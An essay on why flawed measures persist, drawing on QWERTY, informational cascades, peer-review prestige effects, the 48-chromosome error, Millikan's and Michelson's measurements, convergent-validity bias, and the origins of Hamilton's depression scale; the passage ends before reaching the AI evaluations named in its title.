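# How Early Authority Entrenched Flawed Measures, and What It Means for AI Evaluations in Law

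## What it means for a flawed measure to become entrenched

For more than thirty years, biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. The figure came from the zoologist Theophilus Painter, who settled on it in the early 1920s, and other researchers kept reporting it until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. A better count can correct a wrong one. Flaws in an inherited test, formula or cut-off tend to cause trouble for longer, because schools, clinics and governments keep applying it after specialists have described its faults.

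A clinic may want to know how depressed its patients are. Depression is the construct, the thing the clinic wants to assess, and nobody can observe it directly as they can height. The clinic's ten-item questionnaire is the instrument. The measure (or metric) is the rule that turns the answers into a number or a category, for example "add up the ten answers and count anyone above a certain total as depressed". The clinic could apply other rules to the same questionnaire. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, point out that a researcher can make a sum score out of ten items in 1,023 different ways, depending on which items are included.

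A measure is reliable if it gives about the same score each time it is used on something that has not changed. Validity is how far the evidence supports using the score for a stated purpose. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable, and it works well for tracking weight loss but not for finding out what someone weighs, so a measure should only be called valid for a particular purpose. Researchers often leave out evidence of validity. Flake and Fried cite a survey of seven journals on educational behaviour in which between 40% and 93% of the measures lacked it. In the clinic, a bad measure leaves some ill people untreated and leads some healthy people to take drugs with side effects.

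### Three conditions and a further question

Almost every measure has faults, so faults alone do not make a measure entrenched. The philosopher of science Morgan Thompson offers a stricter test based on path dependence. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on early events, because each step makes it easier to continue in the same direction. According to *Path-Dependence in Measurement* (Thompson, 2023), a field's instruments are path dependent only if they are deficient for some purpose, better instruments for that purpose are possible, and those better instruments are at a disadvantage, for instance because researchers ignore them.

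Thompson's own example is the questionnaires that public health researchers use to record people's experiences of racial discrimination. In one, respondents report whether they have met with discrimination at school, in getting a job, from the police and so on. In another, they report how often people treat them with less courtesy or respect than others, and then give the main reason. Researchers regard these questionnaires as reliable and well validated. But the questions mostly concern encounters between individuals, and they pick up episodes that respondents can clearly attribute to race. They miss ambiguous episodes and everyday institutional ones, such as having no access to preventive healthcare. That is a deficiency for anyone studying social alienation, which Thompson suspects, on evidence that is only suggestive, has more to do with the ambiguous episodes.

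The case only partly meets the requirement of a better alternative. Thompson sketches one, in which respondents would interpret short written descriptions of ambiguous episodes, but knows of nobody who has built it. Thompson attributes the disadvantage that new scales face largely to how researchers validate them, which includes checking that their scores agree with those from the old scales.

None of these conditions concerns who made the first instrument, so an obscure person's questionnaire could satisfy them as well as a famous person's. When a measure began with an eminent scientist or a powerful institution, we can also ask whether other people accepted it with less checking because of who stood behind it. "Prestige" here refers to that effect. It is harder to establish than the other conditions, since nobody can rerun the history with an unknown author.

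### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued about path dependence for decades, and much of the debate has been about the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop the typebars from clashing and jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. At the beginning of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. During the typewriter boom that began that decade, some rival makers eliminated jamming by building machines without typebars. Some of these, such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with a keyboard whose home row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of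 typebar-free machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from its arrival in the late 1880s. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each new user of QWERTY made it a little more attractive to the next. Manufacturers could change their keyboards more cheaply than typists could retrain, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

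David uses a model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, to show how little it might take to start such a process. An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The colours' shares eventually settle at levels that depend heavily on the first few draws. The leader's advantage is stronger if, for example, each colour's chance is proportional to the square of the number of its balls. The chance of another red is then 4/5 after one red draw and 9/10 after two. With an advantage of this kind, one colour's share goes to 100% with probability one, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour it will be.

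In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed the claim that a better keyboard had been available. David had relied on the keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s, and on US Navy experiments from the 1940s that were supposed to show that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis had great trouble finding the Navy report. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version of the argument for Reason magazine, describes how a copy eventually turned up with an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

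The Navy reported that 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But it scored the groups differently. It used the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Critics calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's gain by almost half. The Navy's leading expert on such studies was also Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who held the patent. In the 1950s Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. His ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard, and then improved more slowly than ten matched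 typists who kept training on QWERTY.

The critics have the stronger factual case. The large advantage that made the story famous came from a bad experiment, and the ergonomic studies they cite put the difference at a few percentage points at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Still, Strong's trial mainly tested whether people who already type on QWERTY should switch. David's complaint was that the industry had settled on a standard too early, which matters most for people who have not yet learned to type.

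Scholars also disagree about what would count as a failure. In *An Overview of Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) distinguish early choices that do no harm, those that turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen, and bad outcomes that people could have avoided or could still correct at a net gain. They count only the last kind, which they call "remediable", as evidence against markets. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) replied that path dependence had never implied inefficiency, and that a process can lock in to a good outcome as easily as to a bad one. He also thought the critics' test was close to impossible to meet, because if everyone would gain from a move even after paying all its costs, they would presumably have moved already. Where leaving is now too expensive, he wanted to know whether some of that expense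 was avoidable at the start.

The critics' demand seems to me a good starting point for measures, if only because it is easy to skip. Anyone who calls a measure entrenched should offer an alternative and some evidence that it works better, because otherwise the old measure may be the best available.

Thompson's questionnaires do not yet pass that test. But the test can be too strict. If the measure already in general use discourages people from building a rival, there will be no rival to test. A known fault with a known remedy should then be enough to make a weaker case.

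The critics' confidence that markets correct such errors applies less well to measures. Margolis and Liebowitz discuss an example by the economist Brian Arthur in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B gains value faster as more people join. The two are worth the same at 30 adopters, and at 100 B is worth 34 and A only 20. If people choose one after another and consider only the current value, they will all pick A. The critics reply that B's owner would pay early adopters to join, because the later gains would more than cover the cost. A formula for national income has no owner who could collect those gains. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that poor outcomes may last where nobody owns the alternative or where people do not choose freely, and a measure required by law fits that description.

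### The thermometer

Adopting an imperfect measure early is not necessarily a mistake, because there is often no other way to begin. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang found this when he asked how anyone first knew that thermometers were correct. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding evenly as it warms. Checking this would mean plotting the mercury's volume against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains how researchers can adopt an uncertain standard provisionally, investigate with its help, and use what they learn to go back and correct it. He calls this epistemic iteration.

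The first standard of temperature was how warm things felt. People trusted liquid in a glass tube as a measure because it rose when things felt warmer. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives a single reading. So people came to trust the tube over sensation, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with what they felt.

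Giving the tube a numbered scale took much longer. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, lists the reference points that early makers tried, including melting butter, deep cellars and the greatest heat of summer. Even the boiling point of water varied. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 100°C in a metal vessel and at more than 101°C in a glass one. The Royal Society of London had set up a committee on the problem in 1776, and Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam rather than the water. Jean-André De Luc tested the mercury itself by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the mixture should read. When he calculated 40 degrees, his mercury showed 38.6, according to the NYU notes.

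The Royal Society was as prestigious as any scientific body of its time, and here it helped improve a standard. People could detect errors in the early thermometers, and little stopped them from acting on what they found. Chang acknowledges that iteration can also reach a dead end, as in alchemy, and that the only option then is to start again from somewhere else. Thompson adds that iteration refines whatever the first researchers chose to measure, and that nothing in the method prompts anyone to ask what those researchers left out.

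### Four explanations of why measures persist

A measure can stay in use after its faults are discovered for at least four reasons, and each would leave different evidence in the historical record.

| Explanation | Why people keep the measure | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | They trust the person or institution behind it and check less | Researchers doubt or adjust their own contrary results; similar measures from unknown authors disappear sooner |
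| Switching cost | A change would cost them comparability, training, contracts or legal certainty | Users admit the faults and stay; they move once someone makes conversion cheap |
| Good enough for the purpose | The errors hardly affect the decisions they make with it | Direct comparisons find little gain from the rival; users with stricter needs have already left |
| Interests served | Somebody gains from the scores it gives | The defenders are the people who gain; support falls away when their gains do |

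Several of these can be at work in one case, and at different times. Prestige should matter most in the early years, when few people depend on a measure and somebody has to decide whether to trust it. Switching costs grow with use, and they fall on people who can do little by themselves. As the economic history article *Path Dependence* explains, a railway is unlikely to change its gauge unless the neighbouring lines change theirs. A measure might therefore be adopted because of a famous name but survive because of switching costs, in which case destroying the founder's reputation would change very little.

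The keyboard shows how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. Prestige did not put QWERTY in place, since Sholes was a printer who tinkered. Dvorak suspected interests, in the form of a conspiracy of typewriter makers who feared that faster typing would reduce their sales, but David dismisses that idea. That leaves switching cost and "good enough", which both predict that typists will stay with QWERTY. The Apple IIc provided a partial test because it had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, which removed the cost of new hardware. Few people changed, but they would still have had to retrain, so the test could not show which explanation was right.

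If prestige played any part, it favored Dvorak. The critics wrote in Reason that they suspected the scholars who cited the Navy study had taken the citation from one another without reading the study.

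## Why later workers follow a respected first measurer

Citing a study without reading it is risky but often reasonable, because nobody has time to check everything and acceptance by several competent people is some evidence for a result. But an onlooker can see how many people accepted the result without knowing how many checked it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this can lead to an informational cascade, in which people do best to copy those before them whatever their own evidence suggests, so their evidence no longer reaches anyone else.

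### How a sensible group settles on a wrong answer

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new instrument, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each runs their own test, which is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier researchers decided but not their test results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the instrument is bad. Ada goes first and has only her own test to rely on, so she adopts the instrument by mistake 30% of the time. Ben can work out from her decision what her test showed. If she adopted the instrument and his test is also favourable, he adopts it too. If his test is unfavourable, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. So once Ada has made the mistake, Ben repeats it with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65.

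Cleo sees that Ada and Ben have both adopted the instrument. Ada's test must have been favourable, and Ben's probably was. Even if Cleo's own test is unfavourable, she should still put the chance that the instrument is good at about 57%, so she adopts it. Dan then sees three adoptions, but he knows that Cleo would have adopted the instrument whatever her test showed, so her decision gives him no evidence about it. He is in the same position as Cleo, so he adopts it too, and so does everyone after him.

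The chance that Ada and Ben both adopt the bad instrument is 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and the chance that both reject it is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and Cleo chooses as if she were first. Eventually a pair agrees and the group settles on their choice, which is wrong with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. The chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is only about one in 2,500.

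A researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, while a majority vote among 25 researchers who relied on their own tests would be wrong less than 2% of the time. If later researchers follow earlier ones instead, the group gains very little accuracy from its size, even if thousands of people join it.

Suppose everyone believes that Ada's tests are right 90% of the time, while their own are still right 70% of the time. Her decision to adopt then puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the instrument. If Ben's own test is unfavourable, it counts 7 to 3 against the instrument, which only lowers the odds to 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. He therefore adopts whatever his test shows, and so does everyone after him. If Ada deserves her reputation, the group is wrong 10% of the time, compared with 25% when she has no special reputation. If her tests are no better than the others', the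 group is wrong 30% of the time, which is worse than if she had no special reputation.

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows her, however small her advantage. Suppose Ada goes first and is right 72% of the time, while each of the others would be right 70% of the time alone, and everybody knows this. They all copy her, so the group is wrong 28% of the time, which is worse than if she had no advantage. She would have to be right more than about 75% of the time before deferring to her helped.

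Information is lost here without anyone being foolish or servile, because the researchers keep their test results to themselves. If they published those results as well as their decisions, three unfavourable tests would outweigh Ada's favourable one, even with her reputation at 90%. Scientists do publish results, which is the main reason to doubt that the model describes them. It applies only so far as they withhold, adjust or discount results that disagree with the accepted one. Bikhchandani and colleagues also concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to decide everything, and that a disproportionate influence is more likely. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note that watching others can also pool information efficiently.

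Cascades break easily. A million adoptions may rest on only two tests, so one public test, even one slightly less reliable than a private one, can be enough to make the next person go by their own evidence again. In the 1992 paper's numerical example, private evidence is right 75% of the time. After a thousand people, the group is in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nobody publishes anything, 86% if there is on average one public test per thousand people, and 98% if there are ten.

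Good evidence against a measure can help show whether prestige or switching cost keeps it in use. A keyboard layout becomes harder to abandon with each new typist, but a cascade, once started, does not grow stronger as more people follow. If respect for the first measurer is all that keeps a number in use, the number should not last long once somebody publishes good evidence against it.

### What a name does to a reviewer

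Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He drew much of his material from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One of them, a chemist, told her that people would remember the laureate's name on a paper and forget who else had taken part. The interviews can't show that fame caused the extra credit, though, because a laureate's papers may simply be better.

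Some researchers have tried to separate an author's standing from the quality of the work by following fields whose star scientist died, but changing the name on one paper is simpler. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper written by two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University in California, so their institution's standing was the same.

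The editor of the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript, and 534 sent in reports. Each reviewer's copy listed only Smith, only Inoua or no author. The team had kept the paper off the internet so that reviewers could not look up who wrote it. The main comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations had named no author, because a name could not have affected their decision to take part.

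| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the information was newer and the conclusions were better supported by the data. They had nothing to gain by flattering him, because he would not learn who they were. Changing the name moved the rejection rate by 43 percentage points, even though every copy of the paper had the same data. That is a large effect even if, as someone could argue, an author's record is fair evidence about the parts of a paper that a reviewer cannot check.

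The evidence that fame helps an author is stronger than the evidence that obscurity hurts one. In another group, the invitation named Inoua, and the reviewers who accepted were milder than those who saw his name only on the manuscript. Their verdicts did not differ significantly from those on the anonymous copy. The study also covered only one manuscript at one journal, and the reviewers knew that their reports would be used in research on peer review, though not what was being tested. No one checked whether the reviewers would have gone on to use the paper's findings, which is the step that matters most for a measure.

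Popularity can have a similar effect where nobody is famous. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random into eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared from the same starting point.

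In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The worlds also differed in which songs did well. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the page. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which people saw false counts that reversed the true order of popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

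Salganik and colleagues suspected that influence is stronger outside the laboratory, because their visitors could not talk to one another and had few songs to choose from. The experiment is also limited as a guide to measurement, because there is no correct answer about which song to download. People who copy a wrong value for a physical constant can eventually find out, because the constant has a true value.

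### Forty-eight chromosomes

The mistaken human chromosome count lasted the longest of three measurement errors that writers often blame on deference. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that late nineteenth-century estimates ranged from 16 to 38, and most were 24. In 1912 de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary, on the view that men had one X chromosome and women two. In 1921 Painter found the Y chromosome that earlier workers had missed and concluded that both sexes had 48. Two years later he remarked that the best cells showed only 46. Over the following 33 years, at least 40 studies confirmed 48.

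Painter seems much like Cleo. The best private evidence pointed to 46, but the published figure for men was 47, and adding the missing Y gives 48. Painter may have reached 48 this way, though that is only a conjecture, because Ferguson-Smith does not say it. If he did, then Painter, who is supposed to have started the error, was also following an earlier figure.

The rival explanation is that the chromosomes were hard to count. Earlier researchers looked at slices of tissue in which chromosomes lay on top of one another. *The reversal of human phylogeny* (Árnason and Hallström, 2020) describes the techniques needed at the laboratory in Lund, Sweden, where Tjio and Levan obtained a count of 46 in December 1955. The researchers grew human cells in culture to get single dividing cells, then added colchicine, a drug that stops division when chromosomes are most compact. They put the cells in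 a weak salt solution, which made them swell and pushed the chromosomes apart, and then squashed the cells flat under glass.

Bad slides explain why people miscounted, but not why so many got the same wrong number. Counts from unclear preparations should vary, with some at 45 or 46 and others at 49. At least 40 confirmations of 48 suggest that people knew what they were supposed to find and counted again when they found something else. The strongest evidence comes from the biologists Hsu, Makino and Hughes, who each independently discovered the swelling treatment in 1952 and still did not arrive at 46. This evidence is imperfect, because the treatment was only one of the techniques used at Lund. Cyril Darlington, who had pioneered the study of plant chromosomes, was also among the last to report 48.

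Expectation seems to explain why researchers agreed on 48, and technique seems to explain why they stopped. Soviet researchers had been using the swelling treatment since 1934, but Western scientists did not learn of it, which probably delayed the correction by some years. Painter's personal standing explains little, because the figure was partly de Winiwarter's.

Little depended on the old count of 48 chromosomes, and it was abandoned quickly, as expected of an information cascade. Ford and Hamerton confirmed the new count of 46 immediately. By May 1958 Marthe Gautier and colleagues in Paris had found an extra small chromosome in children with Down syndrome, for a total of 47. Anyone who still believed the normal count was 48 would have thought these children were missing a chromosome.

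### The charge of the electron

The best-known story of scientists deferring to a famous predecessor concerns Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil. In 1913 he reported 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated error of 0.003 × 10⁻¹⁹. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so his result was too low by about 3.4 times his stated error. He had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air, which affects how fast the drops fall.

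In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each value after Millikan's was a little higher than the one before, until the figure settled. He thought that researchers who got a number well above Millikan's had looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his had not looked so hard.

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), a post on a website about scientific programming, compares Feynman's story with the published values. The next measurement in the collection after Millikan's own repeat in 1917 is Wadlund's, made with X-rays in 1928. It came to 1.5924, almost exactly Millikan's number, and was below the modern value by more than four times Wadlund's stated error. The X-ray method doesn't depend on the viscosity of air, so this looks like the behaviour Feynman described. But Bäcklin got 1.5988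 in 1929, with a margin of error that included the modern value, and Bearden got 1.6031 in 1931, which is slightly too high. The later X-ray values in the collection are all within 0.001 of the modern one.

The value rose in about three years and then overshot. SciPython finds only two experiments that didn't use oil drops and seem tied to Millikan's figure, and the margin of error of one reaches the modern value. Its collection contains only papers that the site's author could obtain, and none from between 1917 and 1928. Other papers may still show the small steps that Feynman remembered, but on these figures his story is only partly true.

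Oil-drop experiments could agree with one another without any deference to Millikan, because anyone who used the same figure for the viscosity of air would get the same error. When researchers re-examined the viscosity, their results disagreed. Two 1936 papers on the subject put the electron's charge at 1.607 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 1.585 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

The reviews that collected the best values of physical constants may have influenced later workers more than the experimenters did. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge published a review that put the electron's charge at 1.5911 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, even lower than Millikan's value. Physicists who needed the charge for other calculations would have taken it from a review like this. By 1936 Birge had moved to 1.6021. The case suggests that later workers stayed close to Millikan's value mainly because they shared a mistake and had no rival method, and partly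 out of deference in the late 1920s.

### The speed of light

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) reconstructs the strongest example of deference, the measurement of the speed of light. Albert Michelson, who won the Nobel Prize in 1907, spent much of his career measuring it with a rotating mirror. The mirror turned slightly while light travelled to a fixed mirror and back, and he calculated the speed from how far this displaced the image. In 1929 he began his most ambitious attempt, in California, but died early in the project. Pease and Pearson continued it, made almost 3,000 observations over two years, and published the result in 1935 with Michelson's name first.

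The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s. The table compares it with the results that followed, in km/s.

| Year | Source | Value | Stated error | Distance from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
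| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

Instead of using a rotating mirror, Anderson and Hüttel made light flicker, sent it along two paths of different length, and compared the two beams electrically. Individually, their errors are unremarkable, at one to about two times the stated margin. The only odd thing is that everybody was wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

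In 1957 Birge looked back on eight results, from six investigators using four quite different methods, that agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. His explanation was that any precise experiment starts with faults that put its answer far from the accepted one. The investigator hunts for these faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

Isaac compares this with a fable that measurement specialists like to tell. A retired captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon each day by his watch, which he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets the clock by the gun, so the two always agree, though neither is checked against the actual time.

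Anderson's 1937 result and Hüttel's were originally lower, at 299,764 and 299,768 km/s. Both rose to 299,771 only after a legitimate correction that Birge suggested for the way light travels through air, and this accounts for some of the close agreement. Each man had stopped once his result was within his own margin of error of the accepted value, rather than tuning his apparatus until the two matched. This still fits a weaker version of Birge's account, in which people stop looking for faults when their result no longer seems to contradict the accepted one.

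It is less clear that Michelson's fame was responsible. Birge said he was impressed by how stable the 1935 and 1941 results were over some 3,000 observations each, so their apparent precision persuaded him. Part of that precision came from his own analysis. The 1935 observations had a sharp peak and long tails, so he separated them into "good" and "bad" ones and calculated the stated error of 6 from the good ones. Had he used them all, the error would have been 13.3, and the modern value would lie only about 1.3 stated errors away. He had also proposed 299,776 as early as 1934, partly from preliminary data of the same experiment, so in 1942 he was recommending a value he already held.

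Outsiders with a practical problem helped end the agreement. During the Second World War, the British guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which used the time a signal took to return to calculate an aircraft's distance. Its engineers found that the official speed of light gave consistent errors, and that a value of 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them. In the United States, Carl Aslakson was using a similar system, Shoran, for land surveying, and his distances did not match those measured on the ground. He checked the equipment and calculations, and as a last resort he calculated the speed that would make the distances fit, which was 299,792.4. He then learned that the Army Map Service had been studying the same discrepancy, and that Mary Jane Camplair's analysis there implied 299,792.3.

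Some physicists hesitated, and in 1951 Bearden and Watts recommended a compromise between the old and new values. But when DuMond and Cohen assessed the data available in 1952, they dropped every measurement older than Aslakson's. The old value had lasted about twelve years before Essen's result and little more than five after it.

How long these errors lasted seems to have depended less on the founder's prestige than on when somebody had a more precise method that did not share the old one's faults, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. Painter never won a Nobel Prize, yet his count of 48 chromosomes survived for more than thirty years. Michelson and Millikan were both laureates, but Michelson's error in the speed of light lasted about a dozen years and Millikan's error in the electron's charge fewer than twenty.

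### Stated errors that are too small

Later workers can also trust an early measurement too much because its author overstated its accuracy. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old and newer measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. They defined a "surprise index" as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 of the old stated standard deviations from the old value. If the stated errors were right and followed the usual bell curve, about 2% of new results would be surprises. The newer values often fell outside the old margins. Isaac, who draws on their work, adds that the uncertainties attached to recommended values kept shrinking while the values jumped outside the ranges that earlier experts had given.

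Physicists are not unusual in underestimating their uncertainty. When psychologists ask people, including experts, for ranges they are 98% sure contain the true figures, between 20% and 45% of the true figures fall outside those ranges. So an error bar can be too small even when no one is deferring to authority.

Small error bars do encourage deference, however. A stated error is a claim to reliability, and in the cascade model an Ada who is right 70% of the time does the most harm when others believe she is right 90% of the time. Researchers usually average several measurements by weighting each by one over the square of its stated error. With an error of 6 instead of 13.3, the 1935 measurement of the speed of light gets almost five times as much weight, so even people who combined the figures correctly would have given it far too much influence.

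Physicists have since found a way to deal with investigators who stop looking for faults too soon. In a blind analysis, somebody shifts the data by a secret amount before the researchers start correcting for faults, so they cannot know whether a correction brings them closer to the accepted value. Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, where a team measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon. An outsider altered the rate of the clock that recorded the data. The team then added separate secret shifts for six groups, which analysed the data by different methods. The team removed those shifts only when every group had finished. It removed the clock's shift only after comparing the groups' results and deciding to publish.

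The same method could have helped with the chromosomes, since an observer who did not know which species was on the slide would not have known to stop counting at 48. But it only helps when people expect a particular number and there is a true number to find. A psychologist with a new depression questionnaire has no equivalent of radar to show that the old one gives wrong answers, and can usually compare the new one only with the old one.

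## How new tests come to be judged by their agreement with the old one

Psychologists usually validate a new questionnaire by choosing its questions, checking that they cover the construct, and testing whether people who score high on it also score high on existing questionnaires. Thompson uses the case of the racial discrimination scales to argue that all three steps favour the scales already in use, even if nobody intends it.

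Researchers mostly choose questions by reading what others have published. If the first studies asked about open insults and left out ambiguous episodes, most later studies will also be about open insults, and so will the questions drawn from them.

They then check content validity, the extent to which the questions cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else, which requires someone to decide what belongs. People who have experienced discrimination may notice that something is missing, but a panel of experts may overlook it because they learned what discrimination consists of from the same literature.

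The last check is for convergent validity, the agreement between a new questionnaire and others meant to measure the same thing. Researchers give the new questionnaire and an existing one to the same people and calculate the correlation between the scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they show no such relation.

Thompson takes figures on all this from a 2010 review in which Bastos and colleagues examined 24 discrimination scales.

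| Step | Methods that can bring in something new | Methods that lead back to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Focus groups (6 scales), interviews (5), other empirical work (5) | Literature review (15) |
| Checking the content | Focus groups, interviews, pretests or pilot studies (6) | Literature review or expert panel (4) |
| Comparing the scores | | Correlation with existing scales (16) |

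Developers could use several methods for one scale, so some of the counts overlap. Still, they compared scores with an older scale far more often than they asked respondents whether the questions had missed anything. The counts show where a bias could enter, but not how many scales researchers gave up because the scores disagreed with older ones. Thompson accepts that comparing scores is harmless in itself. The harm comes if a field requires high agreement before accepting a new scale, because developers will then aim for agreement.

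### Why the better test can look worse

Suppose an old depression scale correlates 0.6 with how depressed people really are, and a new scale correlates 0.9. Researchers cannot observe either figure, only the correlation between the two scales. If the scales' errors are unrelated, depression is all the scales have in common, and their correlation is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Suppose someone rewrites the old scale in slightly different words. The copy also correlates 0.6 with depression, but its errors are nearly the same as the old scale's. A patient with a bad back scores too high on both. If we standardize every variable to a variance of 1, the old score is 0.6 times depression plus 0.8 times an error, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The correlation between the old scale and the copy is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × r, where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.9, this comes to about 0.94.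 The copy appears much better validated than the new scale, although it is a much worse guide to depression.

Even a loose copy of the old scale agrees with it more than the better scale does, as long as r is above 0.28. An instrument with no errors would correlate only 0.6 with the old scale, so any agreement above 0.6 must come from shared errors. But a researcher who doesn't know how good the old scale is can't know where that limit is. Reviewers sometimes treat a correlation of 0.50 as the minimum for convergent validity. A new scale that correlated 0.8 with depression would correlate only 0.48 with the old one, and would fail.

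Checking a new scale's agreement with the old one is still worthwhile because it exposes scales that measure nothing, since they won't correlate with the old one. But it can't show which of the scales that pass is better. A low correlation may also mean that the new scale measures a different construct. Thompson considers whether discrimination by individuals and by institutions might be two constructs, each needing its own scale. This question is hard to settle because evidence for separating them would have to come from a wider range of scales than now exists.

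A third source of evidence can show which scale is better if its errors are unrelated to those of the scales. Suppose nurses' notes on how patients get through the day are such a source and correlate 0.7 with depression. The notes would correlate 0.42 with the old scale, 0.42 with the copy and 0.63 with the better scale, which puts the three in the right order. Radar provided this kind of evidence for the speed of light. Drug trials provide similar but less decisive evidence for depression scales. If a drug relieves depression, a better scale should more clearly separate the patients who took it from those who took a placebo.

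### How Hamilton's scale became the standard

The psychiatrist Max Hamilton, at the University of Leeds, published his depression scale in 1960. A clinician interviews the patient, rates 17 symptoms, including low mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss, from 0 to 4 or from 0 to 2, and adds up the ratings.

Hamilton meant the scale for patients already diagnosed with depression by a psychiatrist, not for making the diagnosis. He wanted two psychiatrists to rate each patient and add their scores together. He admitted that the scale had "room for improvement", and the 1960 paper drew on only 49 patients, all men. When he described individual patients, he looked at the pattern of their symptoms, not their total score.

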